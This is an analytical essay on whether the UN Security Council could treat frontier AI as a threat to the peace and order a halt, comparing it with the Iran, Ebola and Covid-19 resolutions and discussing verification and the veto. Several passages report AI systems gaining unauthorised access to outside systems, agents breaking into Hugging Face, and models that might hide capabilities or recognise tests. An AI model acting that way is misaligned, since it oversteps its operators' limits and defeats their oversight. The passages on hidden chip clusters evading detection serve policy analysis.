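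AI raises all of these doubts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems. Unlike the other two risks, loss of control does not depend mostly on what people intend.

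Iran's officials knew what they had done with the gas, so a truthful answer would have ended the doubt. An AI company controls access to its models and records, but it may not know how its next model will behave. If it opened everything to outsiders, they might only come to share its uncertainty. One of the better arguments for a low standard of proof against Iran was that the suspected state controlled the evidence, and that argument is weaker when nobody knows the answer.

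### What the Council wrote about Ebola and Covid-19

The Council has dealt with dangers that nobody intended, chiefly epidemics. In resolution 2177, adopted unanimously on 18 September 2014, it determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security (full text in United Nations, *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)*, 2014). According to The Global Observatory, the Council had never before said this about a health issue.

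The Council also explained how a disease could endanger peace, warning in the preamble that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-affected countries and might lead to more civil unrest, social tensions and a worse security climate. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told the meeting that cases were doubling every three weeks.

Resolution 2177, on Ebola, is a good precedent for finding a threat to the peace that no one intends. The presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had written to ask for help, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Council that Ebola "was not the making of any of our countries", so the Council did not have to judge anyone's honesty or motives.

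Security Council Resolution 2177 (2014), on the Ebola outbreak, is a poor precedent for ordering anyone to stop an activity. The Council did not cite Chapter VII, and it only encouraged, urged and called on governments to act. It asked other countries to end their overreaction by lifting the travel and border restrictions that were isolating the affected states.

The Council was more cautious about Covid-19. Resolution 2532, reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (2020), described the pandemic's "unprecedented extent" only as "likely to endanger" international peace and security. All fifteen members voted for the resolution, which demanded a general ceasefire in the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, again without citing Chapter VII. Both steps concerned armies and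 armed groups, whose fighting would hinder the medical response.

By then Covid-19 had killed far more people than Ebola had when the Council called that outbreak a threat, so the scale of the danger does not explain the weaker wording. Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, attributes the Council's long silence before July to political disagreements among the permanent members, most notably China and the United States. Even a danger that nobody intended can evidently divide the Council. Pobjie adds that the choice between the two labels is political before it is legal.

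### Whether the Ebola finding was a threat determination

Pobjie argues that neither health resolution contains a finding under Article 39. She reads a "threat to international peace and security" as a broad category that belongs to Article 24, and a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 as a narrower one that requires damage to be more likely and more severe.

The Ebola resolution's phrase "threat to international peace and security", where Article 39 says "threat to the peace", is weak evidence that the Council was not using that article. As Pobjie acknowledges, the Council used the longer phrase for Somalia and Rwanda and then acted under Chapter VII. It did the same after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006. The Ebola resolution also uses Article 39's verb, "determining". A better reason to doubt that the Council was using Article 39 is that it ordered nothing that required the article.

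The Ebola and Iran resolutions are both incomplete precedents for an order to halt frontier AI work because of how the systems might behave. Such an order would need the Council to identify a threat to the peace and to use its Chapter VII powers. The Council identified a threat in the Ebola outbreak but did not use those powers, and it used them on Iran without identifying a threat. It did not do both in any of the health resolutions that Pobjie examines.

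Pobjie thinks the Council can sometimes bind states without finding a threat to the peace. She relies on the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, in which the court held that Council decisions outside Chapter VII can be binding. Whether a decision is binding depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter provisions it cites. By this test, she thinks the Covid-19 ceasefire may have been binding, though this is unclear. *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, published by the European Society of International Law, instead treats the whole resolution as a recommendation under Chapter VI.

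Even if Pobjie is right, the general powers she describes do not include sanctions or force. If her argument extends to AI, it would let the Council require states to suspend work, but not punish a state that ignored the requirement. This is an inference, because she writes about pandemics. However, she also writes that the meaning of "international peace and security" will change as new threats emerge, "including due to technological advances".

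### How the Iran record compares with frontier AI

The case against Iran had five main elements, and few of them have an equivalent in AI.

| Element | Iran in 2006 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared activity | Iran had to report its nuclear material and plants | Partly present. Companies publish a good deal, but no state has to declare training to an international body |
| Inspectorate | The IAEA, with legal rights of access | Absent. Outside evaluators depend on what companies agree to |
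| Breached obligation | Iran broke its safeguards agreement | Absent at the international level. There are national laws and voluntary promises |
| Concealment | Eighteen years of unreported work and false accounts | No comparable record, though critics question some companies' candour |
| Inability to give assurance | Inspectors could not rule out undeclared work | Present, and more general than in Iran's case |

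No treaty requires a state to declare frontier training runs or open them to inspection. In a speech to the Council in September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier capabilities, Xinhua reported. Bengio, who also spoke, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. The UN panel he co-chairs assesses research and has no right to enter a laboratory.

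On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety practices, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. The companies agreed to internal and external audits and scrutiny by their boards, and the White House was considering making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, a company that breaks them will have broken American law, but other governments will still have no treaty breach to complain about.

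None of this legally prevents the Council from acting. Under Article 35 of the Charter, any UN member can bring it a situation that might endanger peace, and Article 39 does not require anyone to have broken a rule. But on Iran, the IAEA Board had given the Council an official statement that the country had hidden work and a list of what remained unexplained. For AI, members would have to assemble a similar record themselves from company reports, private reviews and their own intelligence.

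Concealment needs the most careful assessment, because it separated Iran from the 45 other countries that also lacked a full conclusion from inspectors. The AI companies' record is mixed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had disclosed three of them in July. Its first search missed the fourth, which it found while assembling records to share with an outside evaluator. A company concealing incidents does not normally search for more and publish the result. But the late discovery shows that a developer can fail to notice what its own systems have done, which raises doubts about competence more than honesty.

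Critics have also accused Anthropic of playing the incidents down. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists complaints from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that the company told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had given up its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended that change as necessary for flexibility. These are reasonable grounds for distrust, but they are much less serious than Iran's false accounts to inspectors.

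### Why nobody can yet give the assurance

The closest match to Iran's case is the inability to give assurance, and assurance is harder to give for AI. The IAEA had established methods for measuring uranium and searching for traces of it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have "no settled methods" for telling whether more capable systems might resist or escape human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra also finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk, even over months.

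If no developer can give the assurance, its absence does not distinguish a dangerous developer from a safe one, which weakens the case for relying on lost confidence. As in the earlier illustrative calculation, evidence that is almost equally likely whether a developer is innocent or guilty hardly changes the probability of guilt.

Zarif objected that the Council had singled Iran out for a condition it shared with many others. No country could make that complaint about an order addressed to every country with frontier AI work, because the condition they shared would be the reason for it. Such an order would be fairer, but also much more like general legislation, which raises a different objection.

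Cotra's essay suggests another difficulty, which is that an auditor has little to verify or refute unless companies make structured, standardised claims about risk. Iran's declarations were often false, but they were specific enough for inspectors to catch the falsehoods, as they did by weighing the gas cylinders. Without such claims, an AI inspectorate would first have to decide what to check, even if it had full access.

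### What the reviews of current models support

The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic and comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the models covered were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about. Among the report's limitations, it listed that models might have stronger hidden capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believed, and that they might change suddenly as they grew larger.

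Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the company's report "far from adequate" to confidently rule out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

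That reasoning matters more to the Council than the estimate. Limited capabilities can make a model safe for now even if it is misaligned, but this protection weakens as models become more capable. The review therefore gives much stronger grounds for concern about later models than for treating the ones it covered as an emergency.

If an assessment reported low risk but inadequate evidence, governments on both sides could quote it, as they did with the IAEA's reports on Iran. Opponents of a threat finding could accurately cite the low risk, and supporters could accurately cite the inadequate evidence.

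METR reached similar results on whether AI was speeding up AI research, which could shorten the time available to control the next systems. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk, partly because the company had relied on a small survey with overly coarse questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

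In a separate report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what readers were missing.

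Anthropic had shown METR the redacted material and METR openly disclosed the omissions, so the redactions are not proof of concealment. The reason for them is also plausible, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the danger worse. They would still be a serious problem for the Council, because its members could read METR's conclusions but could not check most of the best evidence for them. METR also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Full publication might therefore have left members as divided as before.

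The terms of the October review also show that METR is far from being an inspectorate. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It did not use the veto or ask for redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Iran, by contrast, had no veto over what ElBaradei reported to the Board. A Council that relied on private reviews would depend on the consent of the companies it was judging.

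In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR later investigated the agents' behaviour. Such incidents give some factual support to doubts about how AI systems will behave, because they show systems crossing limits that their operators expected to hold. They do not show that a system could resist every attempt to stop it, and a catastrophe would require much more than a break-in.

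A Council member could reasonably conclude from this evidence that developers cannot rule out dangerous misalignment, that capabilities are growing quickly, and that systems have already done things their operators did not want. But METR's reviews do not support the claim that the models of mid-2026 posed a high risk of catastrophe. Most of the evidence also concerns one company, Anthropic, which may be easier to criticise than its competitors because it allows outside scrutiny. An order against the developer with the most published doubts could lead others to publish less. Iran reacted in much the same way in 2006, when it reduced inspectors' access in response to the Board's referral.

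### What Council members have said about AI

The Council has held formal meetings on AI since July 2023, when the United Kingdom convened the first. Much of the discussion in autumn 2026 was about deliberate use. On 11 September members discussed terrorists' use of AI and drones, and were due to adopt a statement on terrorism. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions reportedly tense talks beforehand, partly over new language about technology. At a November meeting on AI and drones in war, Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 24 November 2026).

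These meetings fit easily into the Council's usual work because they concern one party using a weapon against another. If the danger is that terrorists will use AI to build a biological weapon, resolution 1540 already covers it, and the Council would not need a new theory of what counts as a threat.

The meeting that France convened as Council president on 23 September went further. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control. Xinhua reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told members that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that the systems could be aligned, monitored and kept safe. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026) reports that Bengio called for frontier AI licensing.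 Governments could introduce licences under their own laws without the Council finding a threat to the peace.

尚 and 谭 (2026) reported the permanent members' positions for Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks, and wanted states to write rules together at the UN. The British foreign secretary called for safe systems, openness from companies and better protection against accidents. China's representative asked for equal attention to development and security. Michael Kratsios, for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's deputy representative wanted people to control AI, but thought each state should choose its own controls.

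The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) mentions no speaker who asked the Council to find a threat to the peace, and it reports that the United States rejected international AI controls altogether. The meeting nevertheless suggests that members accept AI as a subject for the Council. According to Pobjie, they had disputed whether HIV/AIDS and climate change were the Council's business at all. The Council can put a subject on its agenda under its general responsibility for peace and security, which is a much lower bar than finding a threat to the peace under Article 39.

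### The case for a preventive finding

Supporters of a finding could first cite the Council's response to Ebola, which shows that it can find a threat to the peace without a hostile actor. They could add that the UN's purposes under the Charter include taking collective measures for the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace". De la Serna Galván (2011), in *Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter (Threat to the Peace)*, quotes this clause as both a source of the Council's authority and a limit on it. The clause supports early action, but the Council would still need to determine that a threat exists.

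The developers' own warnings are probably the best evidence for supporters. Iran denied that its programme was dangerous, whereas the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Council that their technology could be. Altman's condition is that companies should build only what they have strong evidence they can control, and Cotra's assessment is that nobody has settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. If both are right, some current work may already fail Altman's test. Neither drew that conclusion at the Council or in the essay, and Altman might answer that the evidence can be strong enough without being settled.

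Timing also supports acting before there is conclusive proof. Iran was probably still several years from a bomb when the Council acted, and a proper inquiry took until 2015. If AI research is accelerating as METR estimates, the Council may have less time with AI, and a system could escape control before an equally slow inquiry produced conclusive proof.

The Council would also have to explain why doubts about an AI system threaten the peace and not only public safety. For Ebola, it pointed to unrest and instability. An AI system that broke into another country's power grid might look like an attack by the state where it was built, and the targeted country might retaliate before anyone had established the facts. A government might also attack a rival's data centres because it feared what was running there. Both scenarios are inferences that the Council would need to support with evidence,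 but they connect the danger to international conflict, which a warning about dangerous software alone would not do.

Finally, supporters could point out that a finding about AI behaviour doesn't require accusing anyone. Iran resented the suggestion that it was lying, whereas governments that hosted AI companies might find it easier to accept that everyone faced the same technical problem. The Covid-19 negotiations suggest that this advantage may be limited.

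### Whether any technology would then qualify

Opponents could reply that nobody can prove a new technology safe in every circumstance. If a lack of assurance were enough, the Council could declare gene editing, new chemicals or next-generation reactors a threat to the peace and claim power over most of modern industry. Article 39 would no longer distinguish threats from ordinary uncertainty.

The health resolutions do not overcome this objection. In both, the Council relied on the "unprecedented extent" of an outbreak already under way. A finding about future AI systems would be more like declaring a threat because a virus might one day escape from a laboratory. The danger might be just as real, but the Council would have no deaths or rate of spread to cite.

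Findings about a technology in general also face a legal objection. De la Serna Galván explains that the Council tied its threat findings to specific situations until resolution 1373 on terrorism in 2001 and resolution 1540 on weapons in 2004, which imposed general duties on every state because of an abstract danger. Some scholars she cites regard this as legislating and argue that the Charter authorizes the Council to enforce the law in particular cases but not to make law for every state.

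An order covering all frontier AI work would face the same criticism. Its supporters could cite resolutions 1373 and 1540 as precedents, but both were aimed at people who meant to do harm, whereas frontier AI work also produces medicines, mathematics and large revenues. The objection would be weaker if the Council named a particular type of system or series of training runs, but it would then need evidence about those.

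Opponents could also adapt Russia's argument from 2006 and warn that a government wanting to attack a rival's data centres could cite a finding that frontier AI threatened the peace, even if the Council had not authorised force. After the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, this concern is hard to dismiss as purely theoretical.

The claim that any technology would qualify as a threat to the peace holds only if a lack of assurance is enough by itself. The Council could also require evidence that similar systems had already acted outside their operators' control, a plausible way for the harm to cross borders and become irreversible, and a reason why waiting would remove the chance to prevent it. Most new products would not meet these requirements. A dangerous medicine, for example, usually harms the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it. Some research on engineered viruses might meet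 them, but that is not obviously a flaw in the test.

These conditions are inferred from the Iran and health cases and do not appear in the Charter. The Council could adopt them and ignore them a year later, since courts hardly review its threat findings. They would protect against overreach only if members stated their reasons and other governments held them to those reasons in the next case.

Frontier AI in late 2026 meets the conditions only in part. Systems have escaped some of their operators' limits, and the speed of progress is a reason not to wait. But the claim that such incidents could lead to an irreversible international catastrophe still rests mostly on argument, and the best outside reviewers thought the risk from the models they examined was low. On that evidence, the Council could defend the language it used for Covid-19, that the situation is likely to endanger peace if it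 continues. A determination under Article 39 would be premature for those models. It would be much easier to defend for later models if reviewers could no longer cite limited capabilities as the main reason for their confidence.

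## What an order to halt frontier AI work would have to contain

If reviewers lost that confidence in a later model and the Council then made the determination, it would still have to write an order that governments could obey and inspectors could check. Resolutions 1696 and 1737 show which clauses such an order needs, but the Council could write them more easily for Iran's centrifuges than for AI.

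| Clause | Iran, 2006 | Choices for an AI order |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Iran alone | One state, the states with leading developers, or every state |
| Activity | Enrichment and reprocessing, including research, and later heavy-water work | Large training runs, research, or both |
| Verifier | The IAEA | Private evaluators, national inspectors or a new international body |
| Deadline | One month | Days for the largest sites, months for the rest |
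| Existing rights | The treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy | Use of existing models, trade secrets, and each state's competitive position |
| Exit test | Verified suspension for temporary relief, full compliance for permanent relief | A date, a technical test or a political judgment |
| Follow-up | Sanctions under Article 41 | Controls on chips and on the machines that make them |

A draft treaty supplies much of the missing detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), building such a system with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.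 Someone who doubts that can still borrow the draft's definitions and inspection rules, but the halt it is designed for might last decades, which is hard to call provisional.

### Who would have to stop

In 2006 the Council could address Iran's government alone, because that government ran the nuclear programme. Private companies do most frontier AI work, but the Council's orders bind states, so each government would have to stop its companies under its own law. The United States did something similar in 1998, when Congress passed a law to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues add that the US government might have to compensate owners if it took over their chips.

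An order to a single state would be the simplest to write, but it would probably do little more than change who was in the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody else did, they thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses of the time needed to reach the existing frontier, not to build something catastrophic.

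An order to every state would avoid that problem but raise the objection that the Council was legislating. Taiwan's status would also make such an order hard to draft, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and is not a UN member. China would almost certainly veto a text that treated Taiwan as a state. If the text treated Taiwan as part of China, China would be responsible for factories it does not control. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

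### Which work would have to stop

Frontier AI work has no physical sign as obvious to an inspector as a spinning centrifuge. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead limit the computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

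| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Other training above 10²² | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve it |
| Anything smaller | No approval needed |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ceiling was already below the frontier when the team proposed it. They set it low because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. The Council could choose a higher limit, such as the size of the largest training run to date. That would be easier to agree on because no developer would lose anything it already had, but it would permit any danger that exists at today's scale.

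Either limit would weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about 2.1 years. An order that capped computation but did not restrict research would then allow models as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

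The Council could respond by lowering the cap, but only to a level that could be enforced. When MIRI explained its thresholds on the forum LessWrong, a commenter thought someone might be able to build superintelligence with 10²⁰ operations, which one high-end chip could perform in about 27 hours. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter wanted a plan that did not depend on one.

For the same reason, the draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. It does not restrict work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. The Council set a precedent by including research and development in its order to Iran, but centrifuge research is much easier to recognise, because a mathematician who finds a faster way to train a medical model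 may also have found a faster way to train every other kind.

The draft would even forbid teaching or publishing banned research. Resolution 1737 only asked governments to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals. American law treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that courts have never settled whether this is constitutional when private citizens create the information.

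The draft by Scher and colleagues lets companies keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 those models did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. METR later estimated that AI had helped speed up progress at Anthropic, which makes that assumption doubtful. If existing models can do a large share of the research, the Council would also have to restrict how people use them, which the team concedes would require more invasive controls.

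### Who would check

The Council could rely on the IAEA in Iran because the agency already had inspectors, equipment and a safeguards agreement. AI has no such inspectorate, and METR and similar evaluators work only with the companies' permission. If its members agree, the Council can quickly create a UN body with legal access, as it did for Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War. That body would still have to recruit people who understand frontier training, most of whom work for the companies it would inspect.

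*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and divides the verifier's job into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking newly made ones, and finding hidden ones. It considers only whether each task is technically feasible, not whether governments would permit it.

They think inspectors could watch known chips reliably, because in the worst case they could shut down the whole facility and confirm that it stayed off. They also think new chips could be tracked, since so few factories can make them. Hidden chips would be harder to monitor. Satellites can reliably spot only data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The MIRI draft would require owners to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors might therefore need to find clusters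 some 600 times smaller than those satellites can reliably detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten also report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources, identified facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so governments with intelligence services and legal powers should find more. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no publicly known owner.

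The technology for remote checking isn't ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Brundage, 2025) describes six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. It concludes that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way, after significant research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection can often replace the missing technology. An order issued in the near future would therefore depend on letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

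Research is even harder to check. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, from automated review of companies' code to resident auditors and sting operations. He cites a study that found about half of the technical advances behind two leading models had been developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. That is below the draft's 16-chip limit, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

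Inspectors would therefore have to pay more attention to people. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter, few enough to interview. He guesses that criminalising the work would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. It also depends on governments being willing to enforce the ban, and a government that runs a secret project will not prosecute its own scientists.

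Inspectors could soon confirm that the largest known data centres had stopped training new models, if necessary by having the power cut. They could not guarantee that nobody was working elsewhere, just as nuclear inspectors can check a known site like Natanz but not an enrichment plant they don't know about. The Council would then be back to the kind of doubt that had led it to act.

### The deadline and the pace of AI

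Iran had one month to comply, while the MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to locate and declare their chip clusters and bring them into monitored facilities. The draft also mentions a staged version, with 10 days for data centres that hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. A staged deadline would halt the biggest runs first, but it would give everyone else more time to hide equipment.

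The Council could lose far more time before it adopted anything. From the IAEA Board's report of 4 February 2006 to resolution 1696 took 177 days. From the finding of non-compliance in September 2005 to the sanctions in resolution 1737 took 455. METR reported in November 2026 that AI task horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Over a given number of days it would grow by a factor of

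2^(days / 110)

The table adds the effect of the threefold yearly fall in computation.

| Interval in Iran's case | Days | Growth in task horizon | Fall in computation needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's report to resolution 1696 | 177 | About 3-fold | About 1.7-fold |
| Non-compliance finding to resolution 1737 | 455 | About 18-fold | About 3.9-fold |

If METR's trend continued, frontier models would go from handling one day's work to about three days' work between the Board's report and the order, and from one day's work to more than three working weeks' worth between the non-compliance finding and sanctions. The trend may not last, METR's tasks are largely about software, and the length of task a model can complete is not in itself a measure of danger. Even so, by the time the members voted, much of the evidence they started with would describe obsolete models.

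The Council can move faster than it did on Iran. It adopted resolution 1718 five days after North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006. Much of the delay on Iran came from disagreement and waiting for diplomacy, while the procedure itself took little time. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Their publisher, Chatham House (2026), recommends preparing for one by setting up diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War "red phones". Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for a system that nobody could shut down, though it makes sense for harm that governments can contain afterwards.

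The Security Council could partly protect its order from its own slowness by letting a technical body update the limits. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. A Security Council committee could have the same power, but the committee on Iran shows how easily two permanent members can stop such a committee from working.

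### Rights that the order would leave open

Iran could point to a treaty right to peaceful nuclear energy, but no comparable treaty gives a state the right to train AI models. A government resisting an order would have to rely on general sovereignty, or perhaps on trade and investment agreements, which a valid order would override.

The Council would still need to specify which activities could continue. The MIRI draft lets owners keep their chips and use them to run existing models, subject to monitoring. It allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, and it bars inspectors from removing data from a training site. Scher and colleagues admit that sensitive information could leak anyway. Intelligence services would have a strong motive to get their own people hired as inspectors, since the job would give them access to a rival's training code.

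Competitive position is harder to protect, because a halt affects leaders and followers differently. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan gives up the American lead. A country that is behind could complain just as reasonably that a freeze keeps it there. The Council could declare that the halt does not determine who may build what later, but it could not give back the lost time.

### The exit test

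The simplest way to end the halt is to give the order an expiry date. If the order lapsed after 90 days unless the Council renewed it, members would have to review the evidence again, which they never had to do for Iran's suspension. Any permanent member could then end the halt by vetoing renewal, whereas without an expiry date, any of them could prolong it by vetoing repeal. An expiry date is easier to defend when the evidence is weak, because an unjustified halt would end without a further vote.

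A technical test would address the danger more directly, but nobody could pass a demanding one at present. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their halt once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the relevant problems and experts agree that the methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse, and possibly answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A halt that depended on such proof might never end, which would make it much closer to a ban than to a suspension.

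A narrower order could set more specific conditions for lifting it. If the Council had halted one series of training runs after a system escaped its operators' control, it could let the work resume once the host government had handed over the records, inspectors had tested the system, and the developer had explained and fixed the fault. These are things a government can do, unlike restoring everyone's confidence. However, meeting these conditions would show little about the next system, and a model that detected that it was being tested might pass without being safe.

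### Follow-up measures

If a state refused to stop, the Council could impose sanctions under Article 41, as it did with Iran. The obvious sanction is an embargo on AI chips and the machines that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies supply these. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Such an embargo could therefore be tighter than the one on Iran's centrifuge parts.

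A chip embargo would work slowly, because the state would keep the chips it already had, which typically stay useful for a few years. It would work best against countries that import all their chips. China has its own emerging chip industry, and an embargo on the United States would need the help of American companies and close American allies.

The MIRI draft goes much further than sanctions. As a last resort, it lets members sabotage or bomb facilities if they have credible evidence that the facilities are being used to develop superintelligence, and the other members promise not to treat this as a provocation. Members should normally take other steps first, including an appeal to the Security Council. The draft also removes the need to prove intent by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. That presumption would have spared the Council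 much argument over Iran. But combining it with permission to bomb is dangerous, because a miscounted training run could then be grounds for an attack.

Scher and colleagues base these attacks on self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter, which refers to an armed attack. On any ordinary reading, a training run is not an armed attack. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, openly states that it was written by people not well versed in international law. Given Russia's worries over the Iran resolution, a Council order on AI would probably need a sentence explicitly ruling out force before several members would support it.

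### The veto over AI

The United States and China host the leading AI developers, and each can veto an order to stop work on its own territory, because the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII.

An order covering the United States or China could pass only if that country voted in favour or abstained. Russia and China let the Iran resolution pass, but it applied to another country. Here, Washington and Beijing would be accepting a restriction on their own companies, and each would presumably want proof that the other had stopped. Agreeing on how to provide that proof would require them to negotiate most of a treaty.

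Neither the United States nor China showed any sign of wanting a halt in autumn 2026. At the Council's September meeting, the United States rejected both a pause and international controls. China's call for equal attention to development and security leaves more room for negotiation, but it is not a request for a halt. Scher and colleagues had written a year earlier that neither country was worried enough to agree to one.

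On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed something milder, a "Manchester Compact" that he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

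None of the four is a duty to stop, and the G20 cannot bind its members. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) points out that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. But incident reports and independent checks are two of the things the Council had for Iran and lacks for AI. If the compact produced them, a later Council would at least have a common record to debate.

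### Other ways to stop the work

The Council could address every state with a general order modelled on resolution 1540, the 2004 resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. An AI version might require every government to license large training runs, report serious incidents and have the legal power to halt a run. The permanent members might find this easier to accept because it would single nobody out and would let each government write and enforce its own law. But it might change very little, since a government that wanted to protect its companies could pass a weak law and report that it had complied.

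No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so a two-thirds majority could quickly recommend a halt over American and Chinese objections. Both countries would be legally entitled to ignore it. A large vote in favour might embarrass them, and it might encourage other governments to restrict the data centres and chip supplies under their control, which would probably have more effect than the resolution itself.

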